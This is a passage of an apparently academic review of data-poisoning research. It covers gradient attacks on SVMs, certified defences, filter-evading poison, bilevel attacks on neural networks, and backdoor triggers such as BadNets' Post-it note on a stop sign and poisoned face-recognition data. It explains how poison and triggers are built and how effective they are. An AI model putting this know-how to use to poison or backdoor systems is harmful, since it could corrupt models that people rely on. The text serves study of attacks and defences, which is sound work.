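Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on points in a plane. For each of two classes, they drew 25 training points and 500 validation points from a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The centres of the two clouds were 3 units apart. With only two dimensions, they could check the attack by brute force. They placed a poisoned point at each location in a 10-by-10 square, trained an SVM each time and recorded the validation loss and error. The loss and error varied across the square in much the same way.

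Against a linear SVM, the gradient attack moved the poisoning point to a corner of the permitted square. Against an SVM with an RBF kernel, it stopped at a peak of the loss, which also had the highest classification error in the square. Each result comes from a single illustrative run, and mapping the input space by brute force is infeasible for inputs with hundreds of dimensions.

The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained linear SVMs with $C = 1$ to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each SVM had only 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

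Since each attack began with a correctly drawn digit and a flipped label, the error at the first step shows the effect of one random label flip alone. The error rose well above this level as the attack continued, so the optimisation also contributed. Each digit came to look more like its false label. A 7 labelled "1" developed a straighter lower stroke, a 9 labelled "8" became rounder at the bottom, and a 4 labelled "0" acquired a ring of noise. In the one-dimensional example, the negative-labelled poison at 0.6 similarly gains influence by moving towards the negatives.

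The single-image figures show the best of five attempts from different starting images, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues reported in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The original paper had called these runs "exemplary" without mentioning the restarts. An attacker who can simulate the victim's training could also make five attempts and use the best one, so the figures fairly show what such an attacker could achieve, but they overstate the usual effect of one optimised image.

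A second series of experiments gives a better idea of the attack's average effect. The researchers added several poisoned images one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random choices of training and validation data. The error rose steadily as they added more, but it reached 15–20% only when 4–6% of the training data was poisoned. Results also varied greatly from run to run, which the researchers attributed to the small datasets. With 100 training images, the choice of images alone can make an SVM easier or harder to poison.

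### Later tests of the same attack

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) reran the 2012 attack on two of the same digit pairs, with 400 training images and 1,000 validation images. Accuracy again fell steadily as they added poison. The SVM was less robust with $C = 100$ than with $C = 1$, as expected if a higher cap lets a mislabelled point have more weight.

They also compared the attack with a much faster one that needs neither the gradient nor the victim's training data. The faster attack blends several examples of one class into an image that is as typical of that class as possible, then gives it the other label. It took about 11 seconds to produce 100 poisoned images for the 4-and-0 task with $C = 1$, compared with 123 seconds for the 2012 method, and did similar or greater damage. Solving the bilevel problem may therefore not be worth the effort against a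 linear classifier when the attacker can choose labels freely. The comparison involved poisoning up to 20% of the training set, though, and doesn't show that the faster attack would do as well with a single image.

It is harder to determine how much the small training sets contributed to the damage. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested four newer attacks on linear SVMs. On the digits 1 and 7, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the best attack raised the error only from 1.2% to 3.6%. They criticise several early evaluations for using very small datasets, including heavily reduced versions of this digit pair. They do not name the 2012 paper there, but the same objection applies to its training set of 100 images.

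Their other results show that linear SVMs are not generally safe. On Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, the same 3% raised the error by 31.9 points. Much of the difference seems to come from how far the poison can lie from the clean data. Measured across the boundary, the permitted range of poison was about 4 times the distance between the two class averages for the digits 1 and 7, and about 100 times for Enron. Pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness, which keeps a poisoned image fairly close to the clean ones. In the one-dimensional example, a similar limit would keep the attacker from reaching 3, where the poison makes the SVM classify everything as negative.

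### Assumptions about the attacker

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker has unusual advantages, including the freedom to choose labels. An attacker lacks that freedom if users decide which messages are spam. Unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the 2012 attack starts from a deliberately mislabelled example. Nobody tested whether people would accept the false labels on the final, blurred digits.

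The attacker must also be able to produce the input that the gradient computation arrives at. This is simple for digits because the SVM works directly on the pixels. A spam filter may convert a message into features through several irregular steps, and finding a message that produces a given set of features was an unsolved problem. The published method also handles only two classes. It optimises multiple poisoned points one at a time, although choosing them together might do more damage.

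The most questionable assumption is that the attacker knows the victim's entire training set. Biggio and colleagues called this generally unrealistic, but replied that an attacker could collect similar data and design the poison on a surrogate model. In network intrusion detection, for example, the attacker might record traffic from the same network. The surrogate approach is plausible, but they did not test it, and in 2014 Biggio and colleagues still listed it as future work.

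Their other reply was that full knowledge yields a worst-case analysis. A defender estimating how much harm poisoning can do should not count on the attacker's ignorance, and a real attacker who knew less would presumably do less harm. The 2014 chapter goes further and describes the result as the maximum error rate that an attacker can cause. The method cannot establish that maximum, because gradient ascent may stop at a local peak. In the one-dimensional example, an attack that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.37 with a loss of 1.58, although the loss at 3 is 2. An attack that starts at 1, where the clean positives are, would not move because the loss there is flat. The method can therefore prove that an SVM is vulnerable by producing a high error, but it cannot prove that one is safe, because a low error may only mean that the search started in the wrong place.

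## 2012–2018: Other convex models and provable limits on damage

The support vector machine, like logistic regression, linear regression and several other models in wide use at the time, has a convex training loss. This means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. As a result, if the slope is zero at some setting of the weights, no other setting has a lower loss.

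An attacker can treat the training of a convex model as an equation. Training ends at the weights where the gradient is zero, whatever route the algorithm took to get there, so the attacker can use calculus to work out how those weights shift when one of the equation's inputs changes. As late as 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote that researchers had developed poisoning attacks of this kind only against convex learners.

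### The implicit gradient

Suppose the attacker controls one training point $x_c$, and write $\theta^*$ for the trained weights. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*, x_c) = 0$$

If the attacker moves $x_c$ slightly, the left-hand side changes because the point has moved and also because the weights respond. These changes must cancel, since the gradient is zero for the retrained model too:

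$$M + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}M$$

Here $M$ is the change in the gradient when the point moves and the weights stay fixed. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to each pair of weights, and describes how sharply the loss curves. $H$ must be invertible, which a penalty on large weights usually ensures.

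The simplest example has a single weight $\theta$ and the training loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (\theta - x_i)^2$, which is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the data. With $n$ points, $H = n$ and $M = -1$, so the formula gives $1/n$. This matches direct calculation, since moving one point out of 100 by 1 moves the mean by 0.01.

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the attacker's loss:

$$\nabla_{x_c} L_{\text{adv}} = -M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$$

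The 2012 attack used a special case of this formula, with extra bookkeeping because the hinge loss has a kink.

Computing with the Hessian $H$ is the most demanding part. For a model with $p$ weights, $H$ has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. A linear classifier for two MNIST digits has 784 pixel weights and a constant, so $p = 785$ and the Hessian has about 616,000 entries, which a laptop can handle easily. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, has about 11.7 million weights. Its Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries and take up roughly 550 terabytes at four bytes each, and the attacker would need a new one at every step.

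Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a way to avoid storing the matrix. The attacker does not need $H^{-1}$ itself, only the vector $v$ that satisfies $Hv = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$. The conjugate gradient method finds $v$ by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by trial vectors, and the attacker can estimate each product from two ordinary gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta^* + hz) - \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*)}{h}$$

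for a small number $h$. Memory then grows with $p$ instead of $p^2$.

The victim's model still has to be trained almost to convergence, because the derivation sets the gradient to zero. If training stops early, the weights also depend on their starting values and the number of training steps, which the formula ignores. Developers rarely train neural networks that precisely, and an attacker would find it too slow to do so at every step of the attack. The 2017 method of back-gradient optimisation dealt with this by differentiating through the training steps.

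### New goals and new kinds of poison

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, set out the general method for convex learners and used it for subtler goals than a high error rate. Their attacker chooses a target model and minimises the trained model's distance from that target plus the amount of change to the training data.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted an SVM trained on 1,600 wines to predict quality from alcohol content alone. In another, the attacker wanted a spam filter based on logistic regression to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attacks achieved these goals with smaller changes to the data than simpler methods needed (370 against 515 for the wines and 232 against 390 for the emails, by the paper's own measure). But the attacker could edit the features of every training example, which is far more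 access than someone gets by sending a few emails. The attacks were also not guaranteed to be optimal. Mei and Zhu had stated that their SVM problem was convex, which would have ruled out getting stuck at a local optimum, but they later told other researchers that this was wrong.

In their linear regression example, the best attack depends on how the attacker measures change. The data were the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000, and the fitted line fell by 0.1 days a year. The attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by altering the counts. To minimise the sum of squared changes, the attacker tilts the whole series slightly. By Mei and Zhu's formula, this takes 5 days off the count for 1900, adds 5 to the count for 2000, and changes the years between by less. To minimise the sum of absolute changes, the attacker alters only one year, and the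 formula gives about 172 extra days of ice in 2000. The total change is smaller (172 days against 255), but anyone who looked at the data would notice it.

Gradients are less useful to an attacker who can only change labels, because a label cannot change by a small amount. The attacker must instead choose which combination of labels to flip. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by exhaustive search over more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and gave up after a month.

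Their practical method, ALFA, searches for labels that would fit the original SVM badly but that a new SVM could fit well. It copies every example with the opposite label and divides the example's weight between the two versions. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted examples and adjusting the weights, and finally flips the labels of the examples whose opposite-label copies have gained the most weight. This took about three seconds for 300 examples.

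The table below shows the percentage of labels the attacker had to flip to raise the test error to 50%, no better than guessing, on two of the ten datasets.

| Dataset and kernel | ALFA, 100 training examples | ALFA, 200 | ALFA, 300 | Random flips, 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acoustic, linear | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 42.5 |
| acoustic, RBF | 2.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 22.6 |
| a9a, linear | 31.5 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
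| a9a, RBF | 7.7 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 36.1 |

Choosing which labels to flip does far more damage than flipping them at random. With a linear kernel, though, the simple rule of flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary worked about as well as ALFA, and better on some datasets. The RBF kernel looks very fragile with 100 training examples and less so with 300, so its vulnerability in these tests was partly due to the tiny training sets.

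*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first appeared around 2015) returned to the implicit gradient by letting labels take any value in a range during the search and rounding them afterwards. This attack did not clearly outperform the others. On artificial data with a curved boundary, the most damaging attack on an RBF kernel was a random search for groups of label flips that work well together, which raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75% with 10% of labels flipped. The tests also undermined a defence proposed in earlier theory, which favoured kernels such as RBF because they limit how much any one point can influence the model by lying far away. This limit gives no protection against an attacker who only flips labels, because the points never move.

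Other work attacked linear regression. One form, LASSO, penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, so analysts use it to find out which features matter. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018), which dates from around 2015, showed that LASSO's selection became almost random when poison made up less than 5% of a malware-detection dataset. Such damage could outlast the model, since an analyst may reuse the selected features elsewhere. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked ordinary, ridge and LASSO regression by optimising both the features and the response values of added points. Their defence repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest errors, which excludes poison far from the fitted line.

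### A bound on every possible attack

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore asked how much damage any attack could do to a given defence. They studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a convex model on the remaining data. One filter removes points too far from the average of their class. Another, which they call the slab, measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. Together the filters remove every point outside a permitted region $\mathcal{F}$, so poison there has no effect.

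Convexity allows a surprisingly short argument. Let there be $n$ clean points and $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, all inside $\mathcal{F}$. ($\epsilon$ here is an amount of poison, not a limit on pixel changes.) Pick any weights $\theta$ before the attack. The victim's training finds the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the total for $\theta$. For $\theta$, the worst the attacker can do is to place every poisoned point where the loss is highest. The average loss of the trained model on the clean data is therefore at most

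$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $L(\theta; D)$ is the summed loss on the clean data and $\ell$ the loss on one point. Suppose some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 1.2 anywhere in the permitted region. With 5% poison, the bound is 0.03 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.09. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, at most 9% of the clean examples can be wrong. If the permitted region were large enough for a loss of 10, the bound would be 0.53 and nearly worthless.

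Every $\theta$ gives a valid bound, so the defender searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest one. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the bound. The points it finds also form a candidate attack. If that attack causes almost as much loss as the bound allows, the bound is tight and no attack can do much better.

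Steinhardt and colleagues found that this worked well on two image datasets: 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish, 1,800 dog and fish photographs that a pretrained network had converted into 2,048 features each. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% on the digits and 10% on the photographs, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. Kearns and Li's limit would allow 30% error for this amount of poison. Their limit covers an adversary who can insert anything and a learner who must handle any distribution, whereas here the filter restricts the poison and the classes are far apart.

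The bound was much looser on text. A poisoned email has to contain each word a whole number of times, but enforcing this made the optimisation too hard, so Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the requirement when they calculated the bound. The bound allowed for emails containing 0.3 of a word, while the actual attack had to be rounded to whole counts and lost strength. But the text models were also easier to poison. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% of poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filters. Most of those words are weak evidence of whether a review is positive, so the attacker could move a point in many directions without leaving the permitted region.

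These guarantees assume that the filters use the true class averages, which no real defender knows. When the filters estimated the averages from the poisoned data, an attacker with 30% poison could shift them and rotate the slab, so that the filters accepted points far outside the original region. The error on the digits then reached 40%. With 5% poison or less, the digits and photographs stayed safe. The calculation also treats training and test loss as roughly equal, assumes that filtering removes nothing important from the clean data, and needs a clean dataset to start from. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommended it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. It does not extend to neural networks, because an attacker might steer non-convex training into a poor local minimum, where the total loss is higher than at $\theta$.

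### Poison that passes the filters

A year later, the same researchers tested attacks against five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Two were the distance and slab filters, now based on the poisoned data. The others removed points that a first model fitted badly, points outside the main directions of variation in the data, and points far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error whichever filter the defender used. None of the earlier attacks they tested succeeded.

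The new attacks place poisoned points close together. A nearest-neighbour filter would catch a single point far from the clean data, but it accepts a tight group of them because each has close neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison makes it no less effective against a two-class SVM or logistic regression. If some set of poisoned points can produce a given model, then copies of just two points, one in each class, can produce it too, as long as the permitted region is convex. For the SVM, this is because every point inside the margin affects the weights in proportion to its position, so a hundred scattered points in the same class have the same effect as a hundred copies of their average. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get round that by adding a little random noise to each copy.

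Concentrating the poison does not help it evade the distance and slab filters, because 3% of the data can hardly move the class averages these filters use. The attacker therefore has to keep the poison inside the region the filters accept during the optimisation. Koh and colleagues did this in three ways. One of them, the influence attack, follows the implicit gradient and moves the points back into the region after every step.

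The KKT attack (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum) avoids the nested problem by choosing the outcome first. The attacker picks decoy weights $\theta_d$ with a high test error, then looks for poison that would make training stop there. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_d; D) + \epsilon_+ \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_d; x_+, +1) + \epsilon_- \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_d; x_-, -1) = 0$$

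(plus a term for the penalty on large weights), where $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison at the two points $x_+$ and $x_-$. The first term is a fixed vector, and the attacker can search for the two points without retraining. To find plausible decoys, Koh and colleagues trained models on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples.

The min-max attack improves on the candidate attack from the 2017 bound. It adds points that the current model fits badly but a decoy model would fit well. Without the decoy, the poisoned points kept a high loss, so the filter that removes badly fitted points caught many of them.

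| Attack on a linear SVM | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Error on Enron (2.9% when clean) | Error on IMDB (11.9% when clean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 286 minutes | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

The attack that follows the gradient of the bilevel problem was the slowest and weakest of the three, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the KKT attack did not. This result and the success of Cinà and colleagues' blending method in 2021 suggest that, for linear models, gradient-based bilevel optimisation was useful for discovering the vulnerability but not the best way to exploit it. A shortcut like the KKT attack, however, depends on the model being simple enough for the attacker to guess which weights the poison can produce.

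Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method. The attacks still worked against four of the filters when the defender switched to logistic regression or made only a single pass over the data, but the filter for badly fitted points now stopped much of the damage. No person read the poisoned emails, which were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence.

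Penalising large weights more heavily is meant to stop any single point from having much influence, but it is not a dependable defence because its effect evidently depends on the data and the attack. On Enron, with the distance filter in place, a heavier penalty increased the damage because the more constrained model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data. In Cinà and colleagues' tests of the 2012 attack, a heavier penalty helped.

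The influence attack barely affected classification of the digits 1 and 7, as the 2017 bound had predicted. Suya and colleagues explained this pattern in 2023 by proving that, for Gaussian data, a linear model can withstand indiscriminate poisoning without a filter if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the poison cannot lie far from the clean data. The two digits come close to meeting these conditions, but spam and film reviews do not because their classes overlap more and their word counts leave more room for poison.

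## 2017: Optimised poison and triggers in neural networks

In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues found a way to avoid the near-complete training that the implicit gradient requires. They treated training as a fixed number of steps and worked out how a poisoned point affects each one. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues credit them with the first use of bilevel optimisation against neural networks.

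### Running training backwards

Suppose the victim trains for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, x_c)$$

The poisoned point $x_c$ affects the gradient at every step, and later steps pass on the effects of earlier ones. To add up all these effects, the attacker starts at the final weights $\theta_T$ and works back to the beginning. Along the way the attacker keeps a running total $G$, which starts at zero, and a vector $v$, which starts as the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the final weights. For each training step, the attacker updates both:

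$$G \leftarrow G - \eta\, M_t^{\top} v, \qquad \text{then} \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\, H_t v$$

$M_t$ and $H_t$ are the same matrices as in the implicit gradient, but computed at $\theta_t$. The first update adds the direct effect of the poisoned point on that step. The second turns $v$ into the sensitivity of the attacker's loss to the weights one step earlier. At the end, $G$ is the gradient the attacker uses to decide where to move the point.

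In the earlier example, a model learns the mean of 100 points. With $\eta = 0.001$, moving one point by 1 shifts the weight by 0.001 in the last step. The step before also shifts it by 0.001, but the last step shrinks that shift to 0.0009. The step before that contributes 0.00081. The contributions from the last 60 steps add up to 0.00998, almost the exact answer of 0.01, while the last two steps give only 0.0019.

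In this example, a short run gets only the size of the gradient wrong, which hardly matters because the attacker mainly needs its direction. With many weights, the direction becomes less accurate too. If the loss curved 100 times less along another weight, sixty steps would capture only about 6% of the poison's eventual effect on that weight. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, call this truncation bias and note that neural networks often have such uneven curvature. The gradient would be right for a victim who also stopped after sixty steps, but most victims train for much longer.

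The backward pass needs the weights from every training step. Storing them would take 47 megabytes per step for ResNet-18, or 47 gigabytes for a thousand steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recompute them by undoing each step, adding $\eta$ times the gradient where training had subtracted it. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights, because the earlier ones are still unknown, so it retraces the path accurately only when the steps are small. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, while computing time grows linearly.

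### Tests on small networks

The first tests used a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, alongside logistic regression and Adaline, another linear classifier. One dataset described 4,601 emails by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other described 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs by 400 features of their behaviour. In each of ten runs, the victim trained on 100 samples, and the attacker used another 400 to measure the damage. The attacker copied training samples, flipped the labels of the copies, and optimised up to 20 of the copies one at a time.

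When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for the linear models and 25% for the network. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. The spam network had only about 570 weights, fewer than a logistic classifier for two MNIST digits, so an attacker could easily have stored its Hessian. The new method's advantage here was that it did not require exact training.

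Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested whether poison designed on one model works on another. Poison designed on one linear model did similar damage to the other linear model and somewhat less to the neural network. Poison designed on the network did much less damage to the linear models.

They then moved to MNIST with all ten digits, but still used logistic regression and 1,000 training images. Less than 6% poison almost doubled the error. In a separate attack meant to make the model classify 8s as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

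Their only test on a deep network was a proof of concept on a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The network had more than 450,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, optimised 10 poisoned images against it, and repeated this on five splits of the data. The error hardly rose. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

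Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least in this simple case and with less than 1% poison. They said the main limitation of their work was the lack of a thorough evaluation.

The poisoned images raise some doubt about even this cautious conclusion. Those designed for logistic regression had visibly changed, while those designed for the deep network looked the same as the original digits. The researchers thought the shape of the network's decision boundary might explain this, since tiny changes to an image can also fool a trained network. But the optimisation may instead have failed to change the images much. In that case the attack amounted to little more than flipping ten labels, which is known not to harm the network.

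### A robust network or a weak optimiser?

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the attack on a much larger scale, with all ten digits, 42,000 training images and poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Back-gradient optimisation lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.53 percentage points, of a fully connected network by 0.37 and of a convolutional network by 0.09. The attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, largely because the method produces poisoned points one by one.

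Training set size explains part of the difference from 2017. Lu and colleagues kept the poison at 3% and varied the number of training images. Both back-gradient optimisation and the 2012 attack on support vector machines did less damage as the training set grew. Tests with 100 or 1,000 samples therefore make attacks on both linear models and networks look stronger than they would be in practice.

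Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), did far more damage to the networks with the same amount of poison. It returns to the implicit gradient, which it approximates without training the model to convergence, and alternates between improving the poison and training the model for another 20 steps. A separate network generates all the poisoned images at once, so the running time doesn't depend on their number. TGDA lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network by 1.11 points in 75 hours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points. An adapted version of MetaPoison, a later targeted attack that computes the poison's effect over only the next two training steps, lowered it by 2.05 points.

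TGDA was not close to the best possible attack either. When it attacked logistic regression directly, it lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, but poison designed for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points.

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) stopped following the bilevel gradient and introduced Gradient Canceling, which extends the KKT attack to neural networks. The attacker chooses the target weights by directly changing a trained network's weights until it performs badly. With 3% poison, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 9.55 points of accuracy, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 13.73. A 34-layer network lost 13.22 on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs. The MNIST poison contained pixel values that no real image has, and clipping them to the normal range reduced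 the accuracy drop to 5.87 points.

Lu and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had been poorly optimised, but they also proved that some target weights are out of reach. The argument is simplest for two-class logistic regression. At bad weights $\theta$, the clean data usually pull the model back, and the poison has to pull equally hard the other way. Let $s$ be a poisoned point's score for its own label. Its pull along $\theta$ is

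$$\frac{s}{1+e^{s}} \le 0.28$$

The pull is small when the score is low, because the numerator is small, and also when the score is high, because the model already fits the point well and the denominator is large. If the average pull of the clean data, measured in the same way, is 0.1, the attacker needs poison equal to at least 0.1/0.28, or 36%, of the clean data, no matter how the attacker designs it.

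For a neural network, applying the same reasoning to the last layer gives a minimum amount of poison, which may not be enough to reach the target weights. For the target weights on the MNIST convolutional network, this minimum equals about 25% of the clean data, while a rougher estimate that fitted the experiments better was 98%. An attacker with 3% could therefore move the network only part of the way. The proof does not limit the total damage, however, because it covers one chosen set of weights, and any others that perform badly would also serve the attacker.

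Liao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the optimiser, because they kept TGDA and replaced only its approximation of the implicit gradient. Their method, KFAC, estimates the curvature of the loss one layer at a time and stores two small matrices per layer instead of one very large one. This raised the damage to a fully connected network on MNIST from 1.48 to 3.99 points and cut the running time by more than half. It also raised the damage to a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 2.04 to 3.44 points.

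The table gives the loss of accuracy on MNIST in percentage points, always with poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient (2017) | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA (2022) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Gradient Canceling with clipped pixels (2023) | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 |
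| TGDA with KFAC (2026) | 5.40 | 3.99 | not tested |

The damage to the convolutional network grew about 65-fold between 2017 and 2023 without more poison, so most of its apparent resilience was probably due to a weak optimiser. Some of the resilience seems real, since logistic regression lost the most in every row, and Liao and colleagues still consider complex models less vulnerable. The Gradient Canceling row is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the target weights for logistic regression differently.

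Networks resist flipped labels. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points. But they changed the labels by a fixed rule and did not search for the most harmful flips.

### How a network learns a trigger

Two other papers from 2017 describe attacks on neural networks that don't use bilevel optimisation. In both, the attacker puts a trigger on some images and labels them with the class that the trigger should produce. For example, to make the network read every digit with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner as an 8, the attacker copies some training images, brightens that pixel and changes the labels to 8. The loss on these copies is the attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$. It is now part of the training loss that the victim minimises, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the parameters that training will reach.

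Training on the clean data barely counteracts this. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a pixel's weight is the prediction error multiplied by the pixel's brightness. The corner pixel is always dark in clean MNIST images, so only the poisoned images affect its weight. Suppose an image of a 7 scores 10 for "7" and 2 for "8". A corner weight that adds 9 to the "8" score when the pixel is bright raises that score to 11 and changes the answer, but has no effect when the pixel is dark. An indiscriminate attacker has a much harder task, because they must change the weights used to classify clean images.

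In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) also tried a trigger meant to make a classifier label each digit as the next one. A linear classifier could not learn this, because a bright pixel adds the same amounts to its ten scores whatever the digit is. A convolutional network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of triggered images, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99.5%. Some filters in its first layer appeared only to detect the trigger. In tests with different amounts of poison, 10% of the training set was enough for the attack to work.

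They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs trained on 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs fell by no more than three points, although with the bomb trigger it lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

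The traffic-sign backdoor partly survived transfer learning. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. For a network derived from a detector without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still made errors more common, but it no longer produced an answer the attacker had chosen. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but this was a direct edit to the model, not data poisoning.

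BadNets assumes an attacker with a lot of control. The victim either pays the attacker to train the network or downloads it from the attacker. The attacker may change the data, the labels, the training settings and even the finished weights, as long as the network keeps the agreed architecture and does well on the victim's clean test data. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers had to adjust the step size or the number of images per step to get training to converge, so those runs do not show that poisoned data alone would have been enough.

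### Backdoors from a few dozen photographs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who can only add a few labelled examples and knows neither the model nor the other training data. Such an attacker could be an employee on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition system. They used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos, and trained a face-recognition network called DeepID from scratch. They counted an attack as successful only if the network named the chosen person with probability above 85%.

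The smallest attack used one photograph of someone other than the target person. The attacker added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data, labelled as the target. In all ten repetitions, the network then recognised other noisy copies of the photograph as the target. This simple targeted attack, in which a model learns a mislabelled input, worked in a large dataset without any optimisation.

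Triggers that work on any face took more poison, and the number varied greatly with the trigger:

| Trigger | Poison count | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern, blended faintly into the whole image | 115 | 97% |
| Cartoon, blended very faintly into the whole image | 115 | 83% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in the training images | 57 | 7% |

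The attacker can use a stronger version of the trigger after training than the one in the training data, and the researchers did this for the last three rows. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean faces stayed close to the original 97.8% in most tests.

Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the dataset but a much larger share of the images with the target's label, which makes the attack less surprising. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so the poison would make up about 11% of all images with that person's label. For a person with only 100 images, the minimum, it would be over a third. The share within a label mattered more than the share of the whole because training drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the data. The attacker also took faces from the same YouTube collection as the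 victim, though not the same images, and a real attacker might have less suitable material.

Real glasses were less reliable than digital ones. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from different angles and found that the poison had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned images, sunglasses fooled the network in every test photograph of two of the friends. For the others, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images, and reading glasses were harder to use.

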